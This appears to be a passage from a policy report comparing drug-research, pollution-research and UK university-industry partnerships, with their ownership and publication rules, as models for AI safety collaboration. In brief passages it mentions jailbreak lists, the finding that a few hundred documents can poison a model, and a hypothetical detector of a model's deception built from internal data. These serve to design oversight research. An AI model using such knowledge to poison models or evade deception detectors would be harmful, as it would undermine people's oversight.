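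Novartis bought the drug's owner for €2.7 billion based on this trial. Fierce Biotech's *Novartis' $2.9B MorphoSys bet stumbles as safety signal delays filing by years* reports that the disease had turned into a more aggressive cancer in more patients on pelabresib than in the comparison group, and that Novartis put off seeking approval and wrote $800 million off the value of its purchase. In November 2026, nearly 16 years after the paper on JQ1, Novartis (2026) still described pelabresib as investigational. Sharing a tool can show many companies where to look, but each company still has to find out whether its own drug is safe.

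### The European design

According to the European Court of Auditors (2018), the EU and EFPIA, the European drug industry federation, set up the Innovative Medicines Initiative in December 2007. In 2014 the EU extended it to the end of 2024. Its total budget was over €5 billion. By 2017 it had funded more than 80 consortia, on subjects from early research to training regulators. The Innovative Health Initiative has since replaced it and covers other health technologies as well as medicines.

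The EU's money goes to universities, small companies and other public partners, not to the large drug companies. The Innovative Medicines Initiative's *Terms of Reference for the Certification* explains that these companies contribute by bearing their own project costs. In a €20 million project, for instance, the EU might give €10 million to the universities while the companies provide staff, compounds and data that cost them another €10 million.

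Each partner keeps the intellectual property it brings to the project (its background) and owns the results it creates there (its foreground). During the project, it must give the other partners access to whatever they need for the work, normally free of charge. Afterwards, it must give them access on fair and reasonable terms if they need it to use their own results. Suppose a university brings blood samples and a company brings a laboratory test, and the university discovers a substance in the blood that predicts liver damage. The university owns the discovery and the company still owns its test. If the company later needs the discovery to sell an improved test that it developed in the project, the two must agree on a price.

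| | Structural Genomics Consortium | Innovative Medicines Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' contribution | Mostly cash, with some staff and expertise | Staff, materials and data, valued at cost |
| Who does the research | The consortium's own staff, with many collaborators | Universities and companies, project by project |
| Who owns the results | Nobody patents them | The partner that created them |
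| Outsiders' access | Free | Depends on the owner and the project's terms |
| Main reason for a company to join | Choosing what to study and learning early | Working on shared problems without giving up what it owns |

The European design lets a company contribute something valuable, such as unpublished trial data, without giving it up. The consortium would be unsuitable for that data because its purpose is to publish. However, the European design requires more negotiation. Two sides can argue for months about the "fair and reasonable" standard, and a laboratory outside the project may not know whom to ask.

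The two designs can also be combined. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists* lists among its funders the EUbOPEN project, which the Innovative Medicines Initiative funds. *Toward target 2035* (Tredup, Ackloo and colleagues, 2024) describes how EUbOPEN brings the two partnerships together to make research tools that anyone can use. So a programme that lets partners own their results can also let them give those results away. Drug companies sometimes give away their own chemical probes too, as *Donated chemical probes for open science* (Müller, Ackloo and colleagues, 2018) describes.

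### Counting what companies put in

A chemist's time or a collection of compounds is harder to value than a cash payment, and the company doing the valuing has a reason to overstate their value. The European rules at least start from what a contribution cost the company, unlike pledges of model credits, which are usually valued at list price. According to EFPIA's *Industries contribution to IMI projects*, companies declare their contributions every year and outside auditors certify them. The programme's office examines the declarations and certificates, and can audit a company's method of valuation.

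IEU Monitoring reports that the EU's auditors found systematic errors in declared staff and equipment costs in a sample of grants from the EU's research partnerships, mostly because of miscalculated hourly rates. The finding covers the partnerships as a group and doesn't show that drug companies inflated their figures. But even a small error in an hourly rate matters. If a company declares 50,000 hours at €100 when the true cost was €80, it overstates its contribution by €1 million.

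Private partners can also contribute less than they promised. In a different EU partnership, for supercomputing, private members had contributed €18.4 million of a promised €420 million, or about 4%, according to Science|Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success securing private resources*. A government that announces the combined value of public money and in-kind pledges can end up having paid nearly all of it.

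Audits cannot establish whether a company would have done the work anyway. A company might already plan to spend €5 million on finding early signs of kidney damage, then bring the work into a European project and accurately declare the full cost. If nothing else about its plans changes, the partnership gains access to the results but no additional research. Similarly, public money for SEMATECH may have replaced some of its members' own spending.

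### Who benefited

Some academics accused the Structural Genomics Consortium of doing industry's work at public expense. The accusation applies more strongly to the European programme, because a company there can own results. But the companies get no EU money, and universities own what they create. It is hard to say how the benefits divide between companies, universities and patients, mainly because few of them can be measured.

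In 2016 an expert group assessed the first nine projects to finish, which were worth over €200 million in total. The projects had produced over 550 publications, laboratory models in five areas, three collections of biological samples and four new companies. The group thought it beyond the programme's scope to show that patients had received new treatments or that companies had saved money. Those benefits would depend on drug companies and regulators adopting the new methods.

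De Vrueh and Crommelin also describe workshops where experts discussed how to judge this programme and a Dutch one. The experts thought that nine of ten proposed indicators of output, such as publications, were measurable, but only two of 12 indicators of that output's effects were. To his credit, De Vrueh reports this even though he works for an organisation that manages such partnerships. The case for the €5 billion programme therefore rests mostly on what its projects produced.

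EUPATI, a project led by patients, brought the clearest benefit to patients, although it made no drug or laboratory tool. By 2017 it had trained nearly 100 patients and patient representatives in how companies develop medicines, and had prepared teaching materials in several languages for use across Europe. Its graduates could then advise on trials and question the experts. Their influence is much harder to trace than JQ1's, because no patent results when a patient persuades a company not to run a badly designed trial. EUPATI was also unusual in how much it involved patients. A review of 75 of the programme's projects found European or international patient groups in only 16 of them, sometimes just to help publicise the results.

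### Where AI safety differs

JQ1 was safe to give away because a stranger with a sample could do little harm with it. Some AI safety results are also safe to share, such as a method for counting refusals or the finding that about 250 documents can poison a model, and the more people use them, the better. NIST's consortium makes the same assumption when it puts its members' inventions in the public domain.

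By contrast, a list of working jailbreaks is most useful to an attacker on the day it is published. Delaying publication until developers have fixed the weaknesses helps, and may be enough when only a few companies' models have them. It doesn't help if thousands of people run copies of an open model that nobody can update. The warning signs used to build Anthropic's nuclear classifier may never be safe to publish.

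The other difference is how far the shared result is from the product. Each company needed years of work and its own patentable molecule to get from JQ1 to a drug, so it could give away a compound like JQ1 and still charge for the drug. With an AI safeguard, the shared result may itself be the product. A developer that hoped to sell banks a fraud filter would have the same reason to keep it out of an open partnership as to keep it out of NIST's consortium, and something closer to the European rules would suit it better.

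In a European medicines project, a partner gets access to results if it needs them. An AI safety project that shares a dangerous test set should also require the partner to show that it can keep the material secure. Negotiating fair and reasonable terms after the work is done could be too slow when new models arrive every few weeks, so it would make sense to agree before the work starts that other developers can use any safeguard against catastrophic misuse.

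Of these ideas, confidential nomination is the easiest for AI developers to copy directly. Each developer could privately tell a neutral institute which kinds of attack worry it most, and the institute could merge the lists and research the shared problems. Developers would then not have to tell their rivals or the newspapers where their models are weak, which they are reluctant to do. Nominations would be harder to keep anonymous than they are for drug companies, because there are fewer developers at the frontier and their products differ. For example, if only one of five developers sells a system that controls a user's computer, a nomination about hijacking such systems would effectively identify that developer.

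The institute would also need a target that its funders could check, like the 350 structures. Such a target is harder to set for safeguards, because a jailbreak fixed in one model may work again in the next, while a protein structure solved in 2006 is still solved. An institute that counted repairs could therefore meet its target every year without making anyone safer.

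## The Health Effects Institute: research paid for by an industry and its regulator

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) studies how air pollution affects health, with money from vehicle makers and from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates them. These sponsors often hope for opposite answers. If exhaust proves more harmful than expected, the EPA has grounds for stricter limits and the companies have to build cleaner engines. Drug companies that share research, by contrast, usually want much the same results as the charities and governments that fund it with them.

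### A structure that both sides could trust

From 1977 the US Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were on poor terms, and their research became what the Health Effects Institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* calls "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives decided they needed a better approach, and HEI opened in 1980 as an independent non-profit. Its founding chairman was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom President Nixon had forced out during the Watergate scandal, so neither side could easily accuse him of giving in to pressure.

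The EPA has typically paid half of HEI's costs and industry the other half. In 2000 the industry's half came from 28 companies, so the average company provided less than 2% of the budget and could do little damage by threatening to leave. Splitting the costs equally also makes it harder for either side to dismiss an unwelcome result as bought by the other.

The sponsors do influence what HEI studies, because it consults them when it writes its research plan every five years. After that, independent scientists take over. HigherGov, a website that republishes US government award data, describes the procedure under the EPA's latest grant:

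1. HEI's research committee invites proposals on topics in the plan. Outside experts assess them, and the committee chooses.
2. The board of directors reviews how the committee made its choice and gives final approval.
3. The successful researchers, usually at universities, carry out the study under the committee's supervision.
4. A separate review committee has experts examine the finished report, and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
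5. HEI publishes the report with the commentary.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) leaves the final judgement of a study to people who neither chose nor supervised it, because scientists who did so for years have a reason to think it went well. The *HEI Annual Report 2025* lists nobody who sat that year on both the committee that chooses and supervises studies and the committee that judges them. It also lists no board member whose stated job was with the EPA or a vehicle maker.

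Publishing every study also matters. Suppose HEI funded ten studies of diesel exhaust and released only the three that found no harm. Each of the three could be accurate, yet readers would get a false picture.

HEI does not recommend policies. In India Environment Portal's interview *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust*, HEI's representative said this is how it stays independent while taking industry money. HEI can report that diesel exhaust damages the lungs without telling the EPA where to set the limit, so a company can accept the finding and still argue about the limit.

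This checking takes time. When Congress's auditors reviewed HEI in 1986, it had completed only four of its 49 projects, which had an estimated cost of $15 million, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*. HEI has since funded more than 390 projects, according to its *Registration is Now Open for HEI's Annual Conference 2026*.

### The dispute over two studies of pollution and death

In 1997 the EPA set new limits for fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. It relied partly on two studies that had found higher death rates in more polluted cities. Harvard researchers ran one, the Six Cities Study, and the other used data from the American Cancer Society.

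Critics suspected that something other than pollution explained the deaths. For example, if people in the dirtier cities smoked more and the researchers had not adjusted for this properly, they would have attributed some of the harm from smoking to pollution. Some critics insisted that the public should have any data that federal money had helped produce. Other people objected that the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and that they and their universities had rights in the data.

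In April 1997 a Harvard dean, James Ware, offered the Health Effects Institute (HEI) the Six Cities data and asked it to reanalyse the study. The American Cancer Society later made a similar request. This was a way to resolve the dispute, because a team that both sides trusted could examine the private records without making them public. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) explains how HEI chose the team and what the team was allowed to do.

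A panel of nine experts oversaw the project. HEI excluded anyone who had worked on either study but included Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, who had both published criticisms of this research. An advisory board with members from the oil company Mobil, the car workers' union and the EPA commented on the plans, and people who have helped to design a test will find it harder to reject the result.

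Thirteen teams applied to do the work. The panel checked them for conflicts of interest, such as having done research meant to support one side's position on the new limits, worked closely with the original researchers, or written the EPA's review of the science. It recommended a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

In March 1998 everyone involved signed a memorandum of understanding, which HEI then included in its contracts. The original researchers kept ownership of their data, and Krewski's team owned its new analyses. The team had to set up a secure computing facility for the data and return or dispose of its copies at the end. HEI promised to publish the methods and results in full while protecting the participants' identities. The original researchers explained their data and commented on the results but did none of the reanalysis.

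### What the reanalysis found

Krewski's team first checked a sample of the original records, then repeated the calculations. It got almost the same answers:

| | Six Cities Study | American Cancer Society study |
|---|---|---|
| Adults followed | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Period | 14 to 16 years from the mid-1970s | 1982 to 1989 |
| Cities with fine-particle data | 6 | 50 |
| Gap in fine particles between the most and least polluted cities | 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre | 24.5 micrograms per cubic metre |
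| Original mortality ratio | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Reanalysed mortality ratio | 1.28 | 1.18 |

The mortality ratio compares the risk of death in the most and least polluted cities after adjusting for differences such as smoking. A ratio of 1.26 means that for every 100 deaths in the least polluted city, there would be about 126 in a similar population in the most polluted city over the same period.

Repeating a calculation can't expose a flaw in the method, so the team also tried other methods. Adding information on physical activity, lung function and marital status did not materially change the results. The team could not audit the air quality data behind the Cancer Society study, so it built a new dataset from historical records and got essentially the same results.

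The link between fine particles and death weakened when the team included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, and when it allowed for neighbouring cities tending to have similar air and similar death rates. In the Six Cities Study, accounting for the general fall in pollution over the years substantially reduced the estimate, but it remained statistically significant. The link was stronger among people who had not finished high school. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible, and HEI's reviewers added that no single study could prove that air pollution caused the deaths.

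Critics could no longer plausibly say that the original researchers had misreported their data or that the link depended on one statistical model, though they could still dispute the size of the link and which pollutants were responsible for it. HEI later supported a longer study using the Cancer Society's data, with 18 years of follow-up in 116 cities, according to DieselNet.

The Health Effects Institute says the reanalysis strengthened the scientific case on fine particles and became a model for independent review. The institute is praising its own work, but a recent lawsuit gives its claim some support. In 2025 the EPA stopped defending a stricter particle limit it had set in 2024 and asked a court to strike it down, but the court upheld the limit in 2026. Orlando Advocate's *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard*, a statement from groups that had defended the limit,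 says the agency used narrow legal arguments and never disputed the science. Still, good research alone did not keep the agency from trying to abandon the limit.

### HEI's money in 2026

HEI's two main sponsors no longer contribute equally to its core work. In the year to June 2025, HEI received $2.2 million in EPA grants for research on air pollution and health, about half as much as the year before, and $5.3 million from industry. The EPA paid another $5.1 million under contracts for a separate energy research programme, so it still supplied more than half of HEI's total income. HEI spent about $2.5 million more than it received and ended the year with net assets of $5.9 million.

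The EPA awarded HEI a new five-year grant of $15 million in September 2025, according to HigherGov. That is $3 million a year, compared with $5 million under the 2015–2020 grant described in the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). If industry's contribution stays the same, the EPA will provide about 36% of their combined funding for the core programme.

The agency may also have less use for HEI's findings. HealthDay's *EPA May Stop Assessing Health Benefits When Setting Air Pollution Rules* (2026) reports that the EPA planned to stop putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The EPA has also tried to close its research office, according to a letter of protest published by NEHA (2026), an association of environmental health professionals. HEI's new grant came from the EPA's air office, so the closure would not necessarily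 end the grant.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) was still working normally in November 2026. Its *HEI Energy Publishes Two Investigator Reports* (2026) invites young researchers to apply for three years of funding and announces a conference in Denver the following April. HEI's rules were designed to stop sponsors from changing the findings, but they can't make a sponsor keep paying.

### How sponsorship shifts findings

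The best evidence that such rules are needed comes from medicine. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that a review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, covered 48 studies and found that industry-sponsored research was more likely to report that a drug or device worked and less likely to find harm. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues combined 75 studies, covering more than 8,000 trials, that compared industry-funded trials with others. Its results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews, including the 48-study review, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

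*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. The odds of a favourable result were about 12 to one with industry funding alone and four to one with mixed funding, which the paper expresses as an odds ratio of 2.9. This ratio does not mean that favourable results were almost three times as common.

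The pattern also appears in nutrition research. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had paid for the study than when no industry money was involved. None of the 16 experiments funded solely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 others.

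These comparisons don't prove that anyone cheated. A company might pay for a large trial only after early tests went well, so its drugs would succeed more often even in fair trials. It might also bias the design by comparing its new drug with a weak dose of an old one. HEI's committees are a good defence against biased design, because the sponsor doesn't choose the researchers or approve the method.

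The medical ratios do not transfer directly to AI. Clinical trials resemble one another in design, usually have disclosed funders, and test a product that the sponsor wants to sell. A test of whether a developer's safeguard blocks attacks is similar enough that the same bias seems likely. But work on theorems about alignment has no obvious result that a sponsor would prefer, and even in medicine less is known about how funding affects basic science.

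Counting biased results in AI safety would also require researchers to decide which results favour a developer. Suppose a team funded by a developer finds a serious flaw, and the developer fixes it within a day and announces the repair. The finding is bad news about the product but good publicity for the company. The 2025 repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic point to a different risk. The companies largely decided which flaws the public heard about, and a comparison of published papers would miss any they left out.

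### Company money in AI research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare large technology companies' funding of universities to the tobacco industry's methods. They argue that funding lets a company appear socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, steer scientists' research questions, and find academics who are receptive to its views. They want universities to discuss whether to take the money and what conditions to set.

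The comparison is a good warning about motives and opportunities, but similar methods don't necessarily produce equally misleading research. Influence on research questions is the hardest kind to detect, because it can distort a field even if every result is correct. If a company paid for 20 doctoral students to study jailbreaks and nobody paid for one to study whether the company should release its models at all, every thesis could be sound and the second question would still go unanswered.

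The main reply to this criticism is that much safety research could not be done without the companies. AISI could test OpenAI's safeguards one at a time only because OpenAI switched others off for it. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure how well the nuclear classifier works on real conversations without the company's help. This reply is strong for research on unreleased models, safeguards and usage data, but weaker for questions that researchers can study on public models, as they did in part of the work on poisoned training data.

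The reply also justifies only access to the company's model, which researchers need. They don't need the company's money, and the company doesn't need to choose them or approve what they publish. Harvard gave Krewski's team its data without choosing the team or controlling its conclusions. An AI developer could give model access on the same terms to researchers whom an independent institute selects and pays.

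### Protections an AI safety institute could copy

Separate committees would be the easiest of HEI's protections to copy and especially useful for joint development. A review committee that had no part in building a safeguard could test it and publish its own assessment. The institute could also put known critics of a developer on the panel that designs the test, as HEI did with Moolgavkar and Vedal.

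Its funders should have no vote on individual projects. The Alignment Project falls short of this, since each funder can score applications by its own criteria. Developers could still say which problems they want the institute to study, as HEI's sponsors do.

An AI institute would need an exception to the rule on publication. HEI can publish everything it learns about exhaust because nobody can use the findings to carry out an attack. An AI institute would have to withhold some details, such as jailbreaks that still work, but it could immediately announce that it had completed a test and give the overall result.

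Splitting the cost would be harder because AI has few large developers. If five of them shared half the budget equally, each would provide 10%, and losing one would leave a serious gap. The institute could require funders to give long notice before leaving, as SEMATECH did with its two-year rule. HEI's recent accounts suggest that the government should have to give notice too.

### Who controls what researchers study

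HEI's researchers can study pollution without a vehicle maker's permission. They can put a monitor beside a road, buy a car and measure its exhaust, or compare air quality with death records. In 2000 the data in dispute belonged to a university and a charity. AI developers, by contrast, control the models that safety researchers need to examine. Developers usually grant access voluntarily, so a developer could stop much of an institute's work by withdrawing it, even if a government paid half of the institute's budget.

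Harvard also cooperated voluntarily, but under pressure. The EPA had used the study to justify a regulation, and industry, members of Congress and other scientists wanted someone to check the study. A government could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to rely on a company's safety claims, for example when buying its models, unless an independent team had been able to test those claims. This would not help with dangers the company had made no claims about.

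An institute could also make access a condition of membership. The contract could build on the 1998 memorandum. The developer would keep ownership of its model, and the institute would choose the researchers, who would work in a secure facility and publish their methods and results, except for details that could help an attacker. The institute could announce any refusal of access so that a developer could not withdraw quietly, but only a law could bind a developer that never joined.

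The agreement would have to be in place before anyone needed it. HEI took about four months to choose Krewski's team and another four to settle the terms of access, and it published the results more than three years after Harvard's request. The Six Cities data did not change in that time, but an AI developer might have replaced its model several times.

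## Who owns what the partners make

Everyone involved signed a statement of who owned what before Krewski's team opened the Harvard data. Few AI partnerships have published terms as clear. The table compares the terms of the main cases.

| Partnership | Who owns the results | Who may use them | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear classifier (Anthropic and the NNSA) | Terms unpublished | Anthropic, which has offered its approach to other developers | Summary of test results in 2025 |
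| Safeguard repairs of 2025 (CAISI, AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic) | Terms unpublished | Each developer uses its own repairs | The companies' accounts, September 2025 |
| DualChem (CAISI and Scale AI) | Terms unpublished | Scale keeps the questions private | Results in October 2026 |
| NIST consortium (2023 contract) | Members keep what they bring; inventions enter the public domain | Anyone | After a 30-day review, with group results first |
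| Alignment Project | Depends on the funder's grant agreement | Depends on the same agreement | Applicants had to explain how they would share findings |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| OpenAI and NASK | Terms unpublished | Terms unpublished | Terms unpublished |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | Members get no special rights | Anyone can use its open-source software | Members and the public get results together |
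| Study of poisoned training data | Terms unpublished | Anyone can use the finding; the team withheld code and data | October 2025 |
| SEMATECH | SEMATECH licensed out its knowledge | Members first, other American companies later | Members had two years' exclusive use at first |
| Structural Genomics Consortium | Nobody patents them | Anyone, free | Open, though members' visiting scientists see results sooner |
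| Innovative Medicines Initiative | The partner that creates them | Partners, normally free during the project and on fair terms afterwards | Depends on the project |
| Health Effects Institute's reanalysis | Original researchers kept their data; the new team owned its analyses | Anyone can use the findings; the data stayed private | Methods and results in full |

The partnerships outside AI and the NIST consortium's original contract, which NIST has since amended, have the clearest rules. The least is known about agreements between public bodies and developers to work on a safeguard together. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains who did what on the nuclear classifier but gives no ownership or licence terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the NNSA could give the finished tool to another developer without Anthropic's consent.

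The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*, a template for the Genesis Mission, leaves the division of intellectual property to a separate agreement for each project.

### What US law gives each side

Under *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, ownership of an invention made through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) depends on whose employees made it. If only the partner's employees made it, the partner may keep it. In return, the partner normally gives the government a free, permanent licence to use the invention for research and other government purposes.

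If a laboratory employee helped make an invention, the laboratory must offer the partner the option of an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use. If staff from NIST and Scale AI together invented a better way of generating test questions, Scale could take exclusive rights for testing AI systems, and NIST could still license the invention to a school examination board. The government would also keep its own licence, so a federal agency could use the invention or pay a contractor to use it on its behalf. That licence wouldn't entitle a rival of Scale to sell tests based on the invention.

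In exceptional circumstances, the government can require the holder of such exclusive rights to grant someone else a license on reasonable terms. One permitted reason is a health or safety need that the holder isn't meeting. This might apply if one developer had exclusive rights to a safeguard against biological misuse and its rivals had nothing comparable. But the power covers only inventions that a laboratory employee helped make, and the holder can challenge the decision in court.

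Under the statute, the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets that it gets from its partner, and this protection has no time limit. The laboratory may withhold commercially sensitive information that the joint research produces for up to five years, even if someone files a freedom of information request. Since 2021, an agency has been able to extend this period to 30 years if the information might need that long to reach the market.

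Five years is long enough to keep a jailbreak secret if developers will fix it next month. It may be too short for a set of secret questions that a laboratory wants to use on every new model for a decade. The extension depends on how long a product takes to reach the market, not on how dangerous the information is.

The Bayh-Dole Act covers inventions that universities, other non-profits and small companies make with federal grants, even if the grant pays for only part of the work. Under *Title 35* of the U.S. Code, a university can keep such an invention if it reports it to the agency, decides within two years whether to keep it, and files for a patent on time. If it misses a step, the government may take ownership. Even when the university keeps the invention, the government gets a free licence. The university must share its royalties with the inventor and spend what remains after expenses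 on research or education.

If a federal grant helped pay for a university's invention, the university generally can't transfer its US rights to a developer without the funding agency's approval. It can license the invention, but it must give preference to small businesses where feasible, and none of the large AI developers is a small business.

Congress wanted universities to commercialise their inventions "without unduly encumbering future research and discovery", according to the U.S. Code's *Title 35* (2012). Those aims can conflict, and the Act mostly lets the university choose between them. Both sets of ownership rules apply to inventions, so partners still have to agree by contract on who owns a classifier's weights or a list of test questions.

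### The Lambert agreements

British universities and companies can start from the Lambert agreements, a set of model contracts that they drew up with professional organisations. *University and business collaboration agreements*, the official guidance, describes 11 models, seven for one institution and one company and four for larger groups. The table leaves out one model that closely resembles model 4.

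| Model | Who owns the results | What the others may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | University | Company has a non-exclusive licence |
| 2 and 3 | University | As in 1, but company can also ask to negotiate an exclusive licence (2) or ownership (3) |
| 4 | Company | University can publish, teach and do research with them |
| 4A | Each side owns certain results | Each can use the other's for research |
| 5 | Company | University can neither publish them nor use them for research |
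| Consortium A | Each partner owns what it creates | All partners can use everything for any purpose |
| Consortium B | One partner, which may instead take an exclusive licence | Others get a share of the revenue or a success payment, and can do research |
| Consortium C | Two partners, each owning certain results | Same as B |
| Consortium D | Each partner owns what it creates | Partners need a further licence for commercial use |

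The more a company contributes, the more rights it gets. Under model 1 it normally pays the university the full cost of the research, and under model 5 it pays the market rate. The models are only starting points and assume English law. The guidance dates from 2018, and *Model agreements for collaborative research* says the government is revising the toolkit to account for Brexit. But UKRI, Britain's public research funder, still directed applicants to the toolkit in February 2026, in *Protecting your intellectual property*.

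The group that wrote the model agreements advises against joint ownership, even though it looks like a fair compromise. Under English law, each co-owner of a patent can use the invention but can't license it to anyone without the other's permission. If a university and a developer jointly owned a patented safeguard, either could prevent another company from using it. The group suggests giving each partner sole ownership of different results.

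### Why patents matter less here

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in return for a public description of how it works. This makes a patent a poor choice for a safeguard if the description helps people get around it. Getting a patent can also take years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that the safeguard protected.

A patent on a safeguard is also hard to enforce. Developers run their safeguards on their own computers, so if one copied a patented method of spotting jailbreaks, the owner might never find out. By contrast, a drug company that suspects copying can buy its rival's pill and analyse it.

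Patents can still help a small safety company attract investors, but much of a safety project's value comes from things that aren't inventions, such as data and trained weights.

### Protection for each kind of asset

The table gives the likely position for six kinds of asset. Internal model data means the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. A contract can cover all six, but it binds only those who agree to it.

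| Asset | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret | What sharing would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Doubtful | Yes, while secret | The whole model, which the recipient could run without safeguards |
| Trained classifier | Perhaps the method behind it | Doubtful | Yes, while secret | A copy on which attackers could practise |
| Internal model data | No | Doubtful | Yes, while secret | Clues to how the model works, and perhaps users' text |
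| Test sets | No | Perhaps, if people chose and arranged the contents | Yes, while secret | Questions that models could learn in training |
| Code | Perhaps the method it carries out | Yes | Yes, if unpublished | How the developer's systems work |
| Know-how | Perhaps, if it includes an invention | Only for written documents | Yes, while secret | What works, and which attempts failed |

The most disputed point is whether copyright protects a model's weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that it probably doesn't. American copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the weights. Weights are also functional, whereas copyright protects expression.

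There is still no settled precedent on who owns a model's weights, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and settings makes a developer the author of the weights. It also discusses the possibility that, if weights are a compressed version of the training text, the people who own that text have rights in the weights.

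Whether copyright protects a classifier matters to partners who want to release it on conditions, for example that nobody uses it to practise evading safeguards. Open-source licences rely on copyright. Without it, the conditions could bind only people who had agreed to them, not someone who got the file from a friend without accepting them.

A test set is more likely to be protected, because copyright can cover a creative selection even if it doesn't cover the individual items. If an AI model wrote the prompts, as one probably did for the nuclear classifier, each prompt may be free to copy, but the people who selected them might own the selection.

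In practice, partners rely mainly on secrecy to protect what they make. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* explains that US law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and can't easily find it out, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A developer can share a trade secret with a partner that promises to keep it confidential, but loses the protection once the secret becomes public.

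Secrets can also leak through ordinary use. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret* lists distillation among the threats to trade secrets and adds that safety rules requiring disclosure may conflict with secrecy. A classifier that returns a score for every attempt is easier to copy than one that only blocks or allows it, but those scores helped make the government's testing of Anthropic's safeguards so effective.

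Like US agencies, British universities have to answer freedom of information requests, and marking a document "confidential" doesn't exempt it. Trade secrets are exempt, as is information whose release would be a breach of confidence. Information whose release would cause commercial harm is exempt only if the public interest favours withholding it.

Contracts fill some of the gaps, but Henderson and Lemley warn that some American courts won't enforce a term that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. In March 2026, however, a federal court in California held that copyright law did not displace Reddit's contract and other state-law claims against Anthropic over AI training, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not* (2026). The court sent the case back to a state court. A confidentiality clause that two research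 partners negotiated is probably safer than terms of use that a company imposes on everyone, but it can't bind a stranger who finds the material online.

### A worked example

Suppose a British university, a public laboratory and an AI developer spend three years and £3 million building a detector of deceptive behaviour. They record internal data from the developer's model while it answers honestly and while it deceives someone in a staged test, then train a small classifier to tell the two apart. The detector works only on that model, because the same numbers would mean something different in another. A rival would need the method to train its own detector.

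The partners first list what each brings, then decide who will own what they make:

| Item | Type | Owner | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method for reading internal data | Background | University | All partners during the project; the developer permanently, to run the detector |
| 500 staged tests | Background | Laboratory | All partners, inside the laboratory's secure facility |
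| Model and its internal data | Background | Developer | All partners, for the project only |
| Improved method and code | Foreground | University | Anyone, free |
| 3,000 new staged tests | Foreground | Laboratory | The laboratory, which runs them for any developer |
| Trained detector | Foreground | Developer | The developer; the other partners for research |
| Notes on failed attempts | Foreground | Whoever wrote them | All partners |

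Each result goes to the partner best placed to use it, so nobody needs a co-owner's permission. The developer also needs its permanent licence to the original method, because consortium model D lets partners use one another's background only during the project. The other three consortium models include wording that extends this right beyond the project.

A rival developer can take the improved method and code for free, but it gets nothing from inside the first developer's model. It can train a detector on its own model, at a cost of perhaps £300,000. The laboratory then runs its staged tests on that detector, charges for the time and reports the overall score, but never hands over the tests.

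**Publication.** The university sends the developer each paper 30 days before submitting it. The developer can remove its own confidential information, and can ask for another 60 days to fix a weakness that the paper would reveal. It can't stop the university from reporting that the detector failed. The Lambert guidance suggests that delays may range from one month to a year or more, depending on the material. It says there is no need to delay publication to protect software copyright, which exists without registration, but that some trade secrets may have to stay unpublished indefinitely. If a doctoral thesis contains such secrets, the examiners sign a confidentiality agreement.

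If the developer withdraws halfway through a project, under Lambert terms it pays for work already done, for commitments that the university can't cancel, and for any staff whose jobs its contribution was funding. If it was paying for three researchers at £80,000 a year each and had to continue until the planned end of the project, it would owe £360,000 for the remaining 18 months.

Access to the model is harder to settle than money. The university and the laboratory keep their own results and may still use the detector for research, but it is useless without the model. The contract should require the developer to leave the version under study in the laboratory's secure facility for another year, so that the university and the laboratory can finish their experiments. They should also test the method on a public model from the start.

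The departing developer keeps its detector and the licence to run it. But it gets no new staged tests, so when it releases its next model, it will have to train a new detector and evaluate it alone. The Lambert guidance suggests considering a rule that nobody can leave a consortium without everyone's consent. Few developers would sign that, so a long notice period and continued access are more realistic.

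### The same project on other terms

Suppose the detector is worth £1 million to each of five developers, including the partner. If the method is free, each of the partner's four rivals spends £300,000 to adapt it and gains a net £700,000. The table compares the negotiated agreement with three alternatives.

| Terms | Who can use the method | Who could pay the £3 million | Publication | If the developer leaves |
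|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated agreement | Anyone | Developer up to £1 million, public funders the rest | After a short review | Others keep the method and the tests |
| Public domain | Anyone | Same | After a short review | Everyone can use everything already released |
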